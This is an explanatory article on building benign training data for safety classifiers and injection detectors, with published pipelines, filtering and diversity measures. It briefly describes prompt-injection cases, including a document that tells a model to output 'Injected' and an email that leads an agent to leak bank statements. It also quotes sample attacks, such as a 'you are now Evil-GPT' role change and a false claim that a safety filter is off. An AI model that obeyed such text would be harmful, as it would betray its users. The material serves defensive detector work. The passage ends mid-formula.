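# Using language models to write the benign training examples for safety classifiers

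## What a detector learns from benign examples, and why models are asked to write them

Many products built on large language models run a smaller classifier, called a *detector*, beside the main model. The detector reads the main model's input or output and flags text that the product should not act on, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon or a web page that hides commands for the model. Developers build detectors from labeled examples. The positive class holds text that the detector should flag, and the *negative class* holds benign text that it should let through. Developers increasingly use a language model, called the *generator*, to write the benign examples. Each benign example that the generator writes or rewrites is a *synthetic negative*.

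Attacks get most of the attention in this field, and Shire and Kim (2026) complain in *PIDS-Bench* that evaluations seldom measure errors on benign text. Yet those errors determine whether people can leave a detector switched on.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each text x a score s(x), usually between 0 and 1, and flags x if the score reaches a *threshold* t. *Recall* is the share of harmful texts it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign texts it flags.

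What happens after a detector flags text depends on the product. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that blocks flagged queries and forwards everything else to the main model unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector at Anthropic that scores an answer piece by piece as the main model writes it, and cuts the answer off once a score exceeds the threshold. A user can sometimes get past a mistaken refusal by the main model by rephrasing, but a detector's block on a query is final, as Shire and Kim point out, because the main model never receives the text.

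Changing a detector's threshold changes both its recall and its false-positive rate. On the benchmark of Jacob and colleagues, Meta's detector PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold of 0.5 and wrongly flagged 2.9% of benign texts. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 lowered the false-positive rate to about 1%, but recall fell to 12.8%. A fair comparison therefore holds one rate fixed and compares detectors on the other. Scores that average over all thresholds can favor a detector that catches fewer attacks at a low false-positive rate. PromptGuard beat InjecGuard on such an average (0.874 against 0.765), yet at a 1% false-positive rate InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and PromptGuard 12.8%. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports a similar reversal. Letting a safety classifier reason before it answered improved its overall accuracy, but at a 1% false-positive rate its recall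 was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

To set the threshold t, a developer chooses a tolerable false-positive rate, scores a sample of benign text, and finds the value of t that gives that rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that their classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Developers therefore use benign text both to train the classifier and to set its threshold, and unrepresentative text can cause errors at either step.

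### Prompt injection

A detector of harmful requests looks for bad intentions in the user, but *prompt injection* involves a third party. An application typically combines its own instruction with outside text and sends both to the model as one string, and the model may then follow commands in the outside text. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, a summarizing tool receives the Declaration of Independence with an extra sentence at the end, telling the model to disregard its instruction and output the word "Injected." If the attack works, the user gets that word instead of a summary. An attack can do more harm when the model can act. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an assistant that goes through a user's overnight email, reads a message from an attacker, and ends up sending out the user's bank statements.

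The definition of the attack also determines what counts as benign. A user who asks outright for bomb-making instructions hasn't injected anything, so an injection detector should treat the request as benign, even though another detector should stop it. Researchers sometimes mislabel such requests as injections. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) describes a test set on which two injection detectors had a recall of only about 21%. Inspection showed that the set consisted of plain harmful requests with no injection in them.

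### What belongs in the negative class

Most messages to a chatbot look nothing like an attack. A benign message that doesn't resemble what the detector should flag, such as "How is the weather?", is an *ordinary negative*. A *hard negative* is also benign, but it shares topic, wording or form with the harmful class. For a detector of chemical-weapons requests, Sharma and colleagues list explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry among the permitted topics. Questions on those topics share vocabulary with questions about purifying restricted chemicals.

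For an injection detector, the typical hard negative is a security article that quotes an attack to explain it. When Google searched a public crawl of web pages for injections, it got an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them from research papers, educational posts and security articles about injection. *The Mirror Design Pattern* tested two detectors on 2,386 documents of this sort. A simple word-pattern classifier flagged 51.9%, and a small version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%.

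Without hard negatives, a detector can rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's moderation model could label the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. One of the four safe examples warned that threatening to kill immigrants leads to jail. Examples like this break the shortcut, but there were too few of them. Flagging benign text because it superficially resembles an attack is called *over-defense*. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a test with only attacks and ordinary negatives can completely hide over-defense.

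Injection detectors also need benign examples in which a document or tool output contains legitimate instructions. An email in which a manager asks for the budget by noon contains a harmless instruction, and so does a software manual that tells the reader which program to run. A detector that treats every instruction in a document as an attack will block both.

Detectors can flag tool outputs even when they contain no instructions. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on the outputs that tools return to an AI agent during ordinary tasks. One detector, PIGuard, gave the maximum score to a banking tool's message "Password updated." It flagged 29.5% of the benign outputs in that test. Because a task usually involves several tool calls and one flag is enough to stop it, this would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. The format of the outputs was part of the cause.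 On a related set of outputs, removing the field names from the records cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed its recall.

### Why small error rates are not small

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 benign conversations and 100 harmful ones, and its detector has a recall of 95%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful conversations caught | Share of flags that are correct |
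|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 48.7% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags more than a hundred innocent users for every harmful conversation it catches. Perfect recall would add five catches and raise the last column from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false alarms. In general, if a share b of all traffic is harmful, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct (the *precision*) is br / (br + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, precision depends mostly on f.

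Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using a hypothetical computer network that produces a million log records a day, about twenty of them traces of an intrusion. Even if a detector catches every one, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means that only about 2% of alarms are genuine, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop responding to them. For two thirds of alarms to be genuine, the rate has to fall to 1 in 100,000.

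The 100 harmful conversations in the table are an assumption, but a plausible one. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. These rates vary between products, which changes a detector's precision. In a worked example, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a defense that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of benign interactions. Its precision drops from 47.6% to 8.3% when attacks drop from 1% of interactions to 0.1%. Developers of deployed systems therefore aim to flag little traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 conversations in a million.

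### The gap between training text and traffic

Let Q be the distribution of benign text in the training set, and P the distribution of benign text that users and tools really send. Training pushes scores down on samples from Q. The false alarms in the table are an average over P:

FPR(P) = Pr[s(x) ≥ t], with x drawn from P.

Now divide all possible texts into regions so narrow that the flag rate e_k inside region k hardly depends on which source a text came from. Write P_k and Q_k for the shares of real and training text that fall in region k. Then

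FPR(P) = Σ P_k e_k, and FPR(Q) = Σ Q_k e_k.

Where Q_k is zero, e_k drops out of the second sum, so no test on samples from Q can reveal it, however large the test. If 5% of real traffic lies in such regions and the detector flags a fifth of it, that adds one percentage point to FPR(P), or 10,000 false alarms per million. Low error on Q is no evidence that the detector is accurate in these regions, though it may be.

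Real detectors show gaps of this size and larger. In Liu's tests, the second version of ProtectAI's injection detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of tool outputs from one set of agent tasks and 66.9% from another. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a detector trained on prompts typed directly to a model flagged nearly every benign document from outside that domain, because it had learned to recognize the domain but little about injection.

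Jacob and colleagues deliberately trained one version of their detector without any chatbot conversations, and it raised markedly more false alarms on such conversations than the version trained with them. But including the conversations reduced recall on application data from 70.9% to 53.7% at the strictest threshold. Adding benign text can therefore lower recall, and a lower false-positive rate alone does not prove that a detector got better.

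### Why not train on real traffic?

Most of this problem would disappear if Q came straight from P. Markov and colleagues did something close to that by adding 60,000 labeled production samples to their training data. They scored their classifier on production text with a measure that summarizes precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The score for self-harm was 0.086 after training on public data and curated synthetic examples, and it rose to 0.621 when they added the production samples. Public text was a poor substitute because it was usually much shorter than production prompts, which often contained worked examples.

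Privacy is the most obvious reason why others do without production data. Markov and colleagues masked personal details before using their logs, and could not release the production test set for privacy and legal reasons. Sharma and colleagues used no production data in their benign pool and collected text from contractors instead. Even data from public web pages may need rewriting. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark built mainly from injections on live websites, replaces the real names, brands and contact details around each attack.

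Developers of a new product need a detector on the first day, before there is any traffic to collect. An established product has plenty of traffic, but nearly all of it is ordinary benign conversation. If one conversation in 10,000 came near the line between benign and harmful, a sample of 100,000 would yield ten useful examples. But errors tend to cluster near that line. To test benign chemistry questions, Sharma and colleagues used a language model to pick them out of WildChat, and the rise in false positives was more noticeable on those questions than on general traffic.

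Logs also contain harmful items that nobody has labeled. Markov and colleagues found that 3.4% of a random sample of production text deserved at least one harm label. A developer who treated 100,000 such texts as benign would put about 3,400 harmful ones into the negative class, training the detector to let similar texts through. The share would be much smaller for a narrow category such as chemical weapons, but positives there are also rare, so a few wrong labels matter more. Web pages pose the same risk for injection detectors. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how site owners and outside contributors plant instructions for models in them.

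A generator avoids all of these obstacles. It can work without users or their data, and it can write near-boundary text on request. The request also supplies the label, though the label can be wrong if the output doesn't follow the request. However, Q then depends on the generator's tendencies. Its outputs tend to repeat a few typical forms (*mode collapse*) and to share recognizable wording and layout (a *style fingerprint*), so a million synthetic negatives may still cover only a small part of P.

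Several kinds of evidence can help show how much this matters in practice, but each has limits. Measurements of repetition or style in generated text describe Q but not its effect on the detector. A controlled experiment trains detectors that differ only in their benign examples, so it can show that those examples caused a change, but only on the chosen test text. Tests on text from elsewhere measure *transfer*, or how well performance carries over to a new source. They rarely isolate a cause, because released detectors differ in much besides their negatives, and Shire and Kim caution that error rates on sets designed to provoke mistakes do not estimate rates in deployment. Live traffic comes closest to P, but figures from it usually describe a whole system in which synthetic negatives are one of many components. A flag rate also combines false alarms with correct detections until someone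 labels the flags.

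## Published recipes for generating benign examples

Three technical reports describe how benign examples were generated in enough detail to follow step by step. Anthropic set the pattern in 2025 with *Constitutional Classifiers*, whose developers listed what the classifier should allow and had a language model write text for each item. Two reports from July 2026, on the classifiers HaloGuard and SingGuard, add the requirement that each harmful example be paired with a benign one that resembles it.

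### Anthropic's list of permitted topics

Anthropic starts from a *constitution*, a pair of plain-English lists of content to block and content to permit. The one that Sharma and colleagues published is for a chemical weapons detector. Its permitted list includes plenty of harmless chemistry, such as "Discussing the chemistry of cooking and baking", and everyday requests, such as "Making a sandwich". It also includes "Creating a fake ID" and "Planning an assassination", which are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, so this detector should ignore them. Without such examples, it could learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

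Other permitted entries look strange on their own because they take phrases from the blocked list and apply them to harmless subjects. The blocked list covers release systems for a weapon, purification of a chemical agent and larger-scale production of it, while the permitted list has "Developing release systems for a computer program", "Purification of natural gas" and "Scaling up production of agriculture". This is presumably meant to keep a classifier from learning to block text because of the phrase alone. The entry "Providing very basic or vague information about chemical weapons" is much harder to apply, because it doesn't specify how vague the information must be, and two models could easily draw that line in different places.

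A *helpful-only* model, trained to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests, then writes queries for the topics on both lists. An ordinary chat model would refuse to write many of the harmful examples. The helpful-only model also writes harmful and harmless answers to the queries, because Anthropic trains one classifier to check users' messages and another to check the main model's replies.

Next, a language model with a filtering prompt removes accidental refusals, which even helpful-only models occasionally produce. If the generator responds to a weapons question with an apology and the pipeline labels it as a harmful answer, the detector learns to flag apologies.

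The last step, *augmentation*, makes more examples by varying the existing ones. The developers translate them, have a model paraphrase them, change the system prompt (an application's standing instructions to its model) and wrap them in known *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). They also combine these changes. In the first version of the system, they augmented both benign and harmful examples. If only harmful examples appeared in Welsh or inside a role-play, the detector could learn to treat Welsh or role-play as a sign of harm.

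Augmentation can also change the correct label. Anthropic's input detector should flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher, whatever the hidden content. A question about baking bread is therefore no longer benign if the user explains a cipher and asks the question in it.

The developers added their fixed pool of benign text from contractors to the generated examples. In preliminary experiments, they also looked for harmless topics that the detector flagged too often, added those topics to the permitted list and retrained the detector. This reduced false positives.

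### HaloGuard's benign twins

Anthropic's two lists have some phrases in common, but no rule matches a given harmless entry to a given harmful one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a pipeline that requires such matching. HaloGuard is a detector of harmful prompts that Astroware AI released for anyone to download. Its constitution covers 29 areas of harm, from chemical weapons to copyright infringement, and 17 areas of harmless use. The developers divided these areas into 2,940 subcategories. Every harmful subcategory must have a benign counterpart, and the software that assembles the data treats a missing one as an error. The rule is workable because the subcategories are narrow, and a specific harm such as arson can have a benign counterpart, while no single benign prompt mirrors a category as broad as "violence".

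The developers publish much of their violence policy as an example. One of its arson subcategories covers choosing and using substances that make a fire spread. Its `surface_cues` field lists terms that appear in both criminal and innocent prompts: "accelerant", "flammable liquid", "pour pattern" and "ignition point". Its `benign_confusions` field lists the innocent uses that a detector is most likely to mistake for arson: analysis of fire-investigation reports, forensic detection of accelerants, campfire skills and fire-science education.

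Together, the two fields supply the benign twin's vocabulary and purpose. For example, the harmful prompt might ask how to pour a flammable liquid so that a building burns faster, while the twin might ask how investigators recognize a pour pattern after a fire. A detector that relies only on the word "pour" misclassifies one of them, so training pushes it to use the purpose of the request.

The pipeline limits each twin's new purpose to one of nine angles: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. Each twin's specification names four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or similar anchors, and ends with an instruction to give no operational detail. A search-based check of the anchors corrected errors in about 3% of the citations.

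These limits keep harmful instructions out of the negative class, but all nine angles suit a professional or a scholar. A camper's question about lighting wet wood fits none of them well, although HaloGuard's own list of likely confusions includes campfire skills. If most twins read like the work of lawyers and investigators, the detector may learn to associate a professional tone with harmlessness, and most users don't write in that tone. The violence policy partly compensates with separate harmless subcategories for figurative speech, such as "crush the competition".

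The developers also vary the form of the prompts. For the arson subcategory, they specify three kinds of interaction (direct request, role-play, hypothetical), three levels of detail and three formats, which makes 27 combinations. A sensitive benign subcategory may get only direct requests for an overview. The risk of this imbalance is that a detector can predict the label from a prompt's form. To partly correct for this, the developers apply the same jailbreak-style wrappers to both members of a pair.

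*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an early version of its detector for which the developers translated only the harmful prompts. That version gave near-certain harm scores to harmless sentences in other scripts, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers now translate both the harmful and the benign prompt in each pair. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls this a partial fix because the detector still flags too much harmless text in other scripts.

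The finished corpus contains 1,259,451 prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Benign, close to a particular harm | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Benign, belonging to no particular harm | 216,137 | 17.2% |

Nearly three quarters of the benign prompts are close to a particular harm, although most real traffic is ordinary conversation. The developers included these prompts to prevent false alarms on sensitive but legitimate questions, and the more general prompts to prevent false alarms on everyday ones.

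Even the general prompts are not all ordinary benign examples, because the developers steer them toward wording that resembles harmful requests, such as innocent role-play that looks like a jailbreak. General prompts also make up only 7.9% of the English prompts. Plain questions may be so easy to classify that a detector needs few of them in training, but they will be by far its most common input in use.

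Each pair, with all its translations and disguised versions, goes entirely into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the detector could be trained on an arson prompt and tested on its benign counterpart, and part of its score would reflect familiarity with the topic.

### SingGuard's 74 generators

Pairs of examples written by one model share that model's habits. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes an attempt to dilute such habits by using 74 open models. The paper presents a detector from the Chinese company Ant Group that screens requests to AI agents, and the agents' replies, for prompt injection, theft of secrets, malicious code and similar threats. Its developers defined 160 kinds of threat in requests and 25 in replies. They give each definition to each model, which writes pairs of risky and benign examples that look alike. For requests alone, this takes up to 74 × 160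 = 11,840 generation prompts.

In another round of generation, the developers put a risky example from the first round into the prompt and ask the models for new pairs based on it. They use at most one such example for each combination of model and threat. The method can yield millions of examples, but the developers keep only about 1,000 per kind of threat, balanced across the models. They then use a translation model to add versions of the English data in 132 other languages.

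The developers also remove near-duplicates within the risky set and within the benign set. They keep benign examples that nearly duplicate risky ones, because the method is meant to produce that contrast.

How close the twins come varies a good deal, judging by the examples that accompany the definitions:

| Threat | Risky example | Benign example |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of an audit | Cites an annual compliance audit and asks for "the complete security configuration" | Cites the same audit and asks for "the compliance status report" |
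| Removal of safeguards | Tells the model that its safety filter is off and that it should now answer | Asks the model to switch off the spell check |
| Ransomware | Asks for a program that encrypts a user's files and leaves a ransom note | Asks how to encrypt one's own files in Python |
| "Evil" role | Tells the model that it is now "Evil-GPT", with no content review | "Answer my previous question again in a different style." |

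The two examples in the audit pair differ only in what the user wants to see. Those in the "Evil-GPT" pair have almost nothing in common, so a detector could tell them apart without learning anything about intent.

The examples for malicious code have another weakness. All twelve risky ones begin with "Write" and all twelve benign ones begin with "How to", so a detector that looked only at the first word would classify all 24 correctly. Several benign ones also contain words that signal harmless intent, such as "legally" and "securely". These examples are illustrations, not a sample of the training data, and 74 models will not all copy the pattern. But they show that risky and benign examples can match in topic and still differ in wording that a classifier could use as a shortcut.

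Every benign example in SingGuard's pipeline was written as the twin of a threat. The fast version of SingGuard has a small classifier for each broad type of threat. The classifier for prompt injection and jailbreaks trains on 106,265 positives and 303,321 negatives. The negatives comprise 88,400 twins of attacks of this type, 99,724 risky examples of other types, and 115,197 examples from a general benign pool. The risky examples of other types serve the same purpose as the assassination entry on Anthropic's list. The general pool also consists of twins, so it contains ordinary text only where a generator wrote a twin that loosely resembles its threat, such as the request to turn off the spell check. The pipeline has no equivalent of Anthropic's contractors or HaloGuard's general prompts.

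### When a requested benign example is not benign

All three pipelines ask a model for benign examples and label whatever it returns as benign unless a check removes it. If one in a hundred of the 602,769 prompts in HaloGuard's near-boundary set were harmful, the detector would be trained to let about 6,000 harmful prompts through, all of them near the boundary, where correct labels matter most.

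HaloGuard's developers found a refusal in Swahili among the harmless prompts. The translation model had produced it instead of a translation, and a filter that searched for English refusal phrases had missed it. The developers now compare every translation with 16 standard refusals using *embeddings*, numerical representations of meaning that work across languages. They discard a translation if its similarity to any of the 16 exceeds 0.72. This threshold separates refusals, which scored between 0.85 and 0.95, from genuine text, which scored between 0.40 and 0.61.

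*Automated red teaming* can produce ambiguous examples. A helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks, and the process also yields examples that are supposed to be benign. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used red-teaming data for the first version of their system and found that it improved the detectors. They left it out of the chemical-weapons version because preliminary experiments showed that the "benign" examples were too similar to the blocked categories and made the training data noisier. They advise other developers to make sure that benign queries from red teaming are not close to the boundary with blocked content.

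That advice conflicts with the reason for generating hard negatives. A detector learns most from benign examples near the boundary, where labels are also least certain. HaloGuard's rules suggest a way to ease the conflict. A twin must stay close to the harmful prompt in topic and vocabulary, but it must not ask for anything that would help someone commit the harm. The rule doesn't settle every case, since the answer to a question about how accelerants behave can help an arsonist as much as an investigator.

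People disagree about such labels too. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 apparent errors of their detector on English benchmarks and concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 731 cases. They considered 77% of the harmful prompts that the detector had supposedly missed to be mislabeled, including "Tell me a joke about men". They were judging their own detector by their own policy, which may well have biased the result in its favor, but they seem right about that example. They attributed only 3% of the false alarms to wrong labels.

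### What a judge model removes

A million examples are too many for people to read, so developers have another model judge them. In SingGuard's pipeline, a large model from the Qwen family labels every example, and the developers discard those whose new label contradicts the requested one. A still larger Qwen model later labels everything again, and the developers use disagreements to remove more examples. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes lighter checks. For a classifier of sensitive files, GPT-4 wrote 2,500 safe documents that look dangerous. The checks tested whether these documents fit the list of categories and whether they duplicated real data. Neither check would catch a document labeled "safe" that contains a real leak.

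A judge catches many such errors, but it cannot catch one that it shares with the generator. Its own false alarms also distort the negative class. Suppose that a share Q_k of the generated benign text lies in region k, and that the judge wrongly rejects a fraction j_k of it. After filtering, the region's share is

Q′_k = Q_k(1 − j_k) / Σ_i Q_i(1 − j_i).

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 benign examples use violent figures of speech. If the judge wrongly rejects 600 of those and nothing else, figurative speech falls from 10% of the data to 4.3%. The detector then trains on fewer examples of the text that the judge most often misclassifies, which makes it more likely to repeat the judge's mistakes.

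*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) presents FakeHarm, a set of benign prompts that sound dangerous. FakeHarm is meant to train a chat model not to refuse harmless requests, but the method would suit a detector equally well. The paper defines 18 types of misleadingly alarming prompt, including words with two meanings, violent idioms, historical atrocities and crimes in fiction. A generator wrote 12,175 prompts, and WildGuard, an open safety classifier, rejected 157 of them as harmful.

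That is 1.3% overall, but the rate varied by type. WildGuard rejected 0.8% of the prompts that play on double meanings and about 6% of those that ask for statistics or imitate satire, though those samples are small (5 of 80 and 6 of 95). The generator may have written more harmful prompts of those types, or WildGuard may have rejected harmless prompts because they sound alarming, which is the error the dataset is meant to correct. We can't tell which from the counts alone. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of filtering carries over the biases of the guard model, whose categories weren't designed for their subject, political persuasion.

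The researchers then had the chat model answer the remaining 12,018 prompts and dropped 63 for which WildGuard did not confirm a compliant answer, leaving 11,955. The loss is small but unfortunate, because a harmless prompt that the model refuses is exactly the kind it needs training on.

A harm filter also doesn't catch factual errors. One benign prompt in the same team's test set is about the aftermath of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened. The label "benign" is still correct, so this error matters less than a wrong label would.

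Judges can fail much more badly in languages they have learned poorly. HaloGuard used a model to check whether translations of harmful prompts preserved the original intent. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. Because the test applied only to harmful prompts, relying on it would have removed nearly all the harmful Amharic examples and kept the benign ones, and the detector could have learned to treat Amharic as safe. HaloGuard switched the test off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

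A judge model's bias is hardest to notice when the same model also labels the test data. SingGuard's benchmark labels are decided by a vote of seven models, with four votes needed for a label. Three of the seven are Qwen models, including the two that filtered the training data, and SingGuard itself is a Qwen model with further training. If Qwen models make the same mistakes about what is benign, those mistakes can affect the training data, the detector and the benchmark labels. The developers also built a benchmark from five outside datasets, which makes the text more independent, but the same seven models labeled it.

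### Which steps matter

The recipes can be run at scale and produce usable detectors. The smaller HaloGuard model averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 90.9 out of 100 on seven public benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competitor. It is much less clear which step produced this lead.

*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes its results partly to its pairs and near-boundary data. But the detector also differs from its competitors in its base model and the rest of its training data. Its generator also imitates the style of real prompts, some of which come from the training portions of the benchmark collections. The larger HaloGuard model had its biggest leads over the best competitor on ToxicChat (8.9 points) and WildGuardTest (7.3 points). Both collections supplied such prompts, so familiar style may explain part of those leads. It is less likely to explain the 6.4-point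 lead on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which is not among the listed sources. The developers report no version of HaloGuard trained without pairs, so the contribution of pairing is unknown.

The later of Anthropic's two systems refused far less live traffic, but here too it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Between the two systems, the developers wrote a new constitution, expanded the list of permitted topics, enlarged the training set, added augmentations, changed the training settings and recalibrated the thresholds. They did test the permitted list separately. Sharma and colleagues note that not all of their practical advice rests on controlled experiments.

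SingGuard's developers retrained their detector on data from each of the two rounds of generation and on both combined. On requests, the smallest model scored 94.55 with data from the first round, 93.20 with data from the second and 94.88 with both. The combined set has 935,405 examples, about twice as many as either part, so the small gain may come from size alone. All three sets contain twins, so the comparison doesn't show what the twins contribute. To measure that, the developers would have to replace the twins with an equal number of benign examples that resemble no threat, and keep everything else the same.

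## Measurements of repetition in generated text, and ways to vary it

A language model has no record of what it returned in earlier calls, so if it gives one harmless chemistry question a probability of 30%, about 300 of 1,000 calls with the same prompt will produce that question. *Mode collapse* means that a model concentrates its probability on a few typical outputs (the modes of its distribution), even though many others would serve equally well, so further calls produce mostly copies.

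The copies are seldom word for word. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. Only the details differ, such as a lipstick stain on a mug or a half-read book. Benign prompts for a detector can repeat in the same way, describing the same situation with different details.

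### Where the repetition comes from

A *base model*, which has only learned to continue text from a large corpus, produces fairly varied output. Developers then turn it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers, and preference training, where it learns to produce answers that raters prefer.

Zhang and colleagues blame preference training, because raters favor familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, such that both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating too. They write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

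r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is real usefulness, π_ref is the base model's probability and ε is noise. A positive α means that raters reward typical text as such. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Preference training maximizes this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The optimum is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

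The last factor is the same for equally useful answers, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. If the base model gives one answer ten times the probability of another, γ = 2 makes the ratio 100 to 1 and γ = 3 makes it 1,000 to 1.

The argument is sound within its limits, but supervised fine-tuning seems to reduce variety more than preference training does. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes the same measurement on 15 tasks for two variants of Olmo 3, another open model. The table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained.

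| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 46% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% |

The Think variant was trained on the outputs of only two other models. The Instruct variant started from the Think variant, whose diversity had already collapsed, and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity when it was trained on text from more sources. Narrow training examples are therefore probably part of the cause of the collapse.

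*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), by contrast, summarizes a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. After preference training, all sampled answers had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in one benchmark. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes models whose output is more varied than the text they are meant to match. A developer can't assume a particular amount of collapse and has to measure it in the model they use.

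### How similar the outputs are

The best-known measurement is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025), which sampled 50 answers from each model studied to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. It compared the answers' embeddings by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

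Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

These numbers overstate how repetitive the answers are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. A fairer baseline is the similarity of two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In the original data, such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of all pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is still two to three times the baseline share.

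Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for 50 metaphors about time each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a sample of human answers to the same requests, so we don't know how much of the repetition is specific to models.

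A detector's benign training examples should be as varied as real traffic, which is itself repetitive in places. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write news articles, product reviews and forum posts to match existing collections of real text. The generated sets had much smaller vocabularies than the real ones. A classifier assigned 68% of the generated news articles to North America and 0.69% to Africa.

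### What the diversity measures miss

Embedding similarity is one of several ways to put a number on variety, and each has a blind spot.

The simplest measure, *distinct n-grams*, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of n-word sequences. "How do I clean a copper pan?" and "What's the best way to polish copper cookware?" have no two-word sequence in common, so they get a perfect score for n = 2, though they are the same request. The measure also depends on length, since longer texts repeat common phrases more often. Karouzos and colleagues used a version that corrects for chance repetition and found that this score can rise while the texts become less varied in meaning. On story writing, the Think variant's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

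*Mean embedding similarity* detects paraphrases, but an average doesn't show how the texts are distributed. Suppose two sets each contain 100 questions. For simplicity, copies have a similarity of 1 and different questions have a similarity of 0. Set A contains ten questions, each ten times. Set B contains one question 31 times and 69 others once each. The mean similarity is about 0.09 in both, although A has ten different questions and B has 70.

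The *Vendi score* separates the two. It starts from the matrix K of similarities among n texts and uses the eigenvalues λ_i of K/n:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i).

The result is an effective number of different texts, which ranges from 1, if all n texts are identical, to n, if none resemble each other. Set A scores 10 and set B about 34.

Flaws in the embeddings affect the Vendi score. If sixteen answers each contained a different idea but every pair had a similarity of 0.7, they would score only 3.9. Karouzos and colleagues found that the average score on sixteen answers per prompt fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished models. The 3.4 doesn't necessarily mean that the base model's answers contained only three or four ideas, although Karouzos and colleagues used a different embedding model from Schaeffer and colleagues, so the scales may not match.

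None of these measures compares the generated text with real traffic. Ten thousand varied questions about poetry would score well on all of them, but training on those questions would not help a detector classify the outputs of a banking tool.

### From repetition to false positives

Suppose that there are 10,000 kinds of benign request. A collapsed generator puts 90% of its probability evenly on 100 of them and 10% evenly on the other 9,900. If Q_k is the probability of kind k, the expected number of kinds among n samples is

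Σ [1 − (1 − Q_k)^n].

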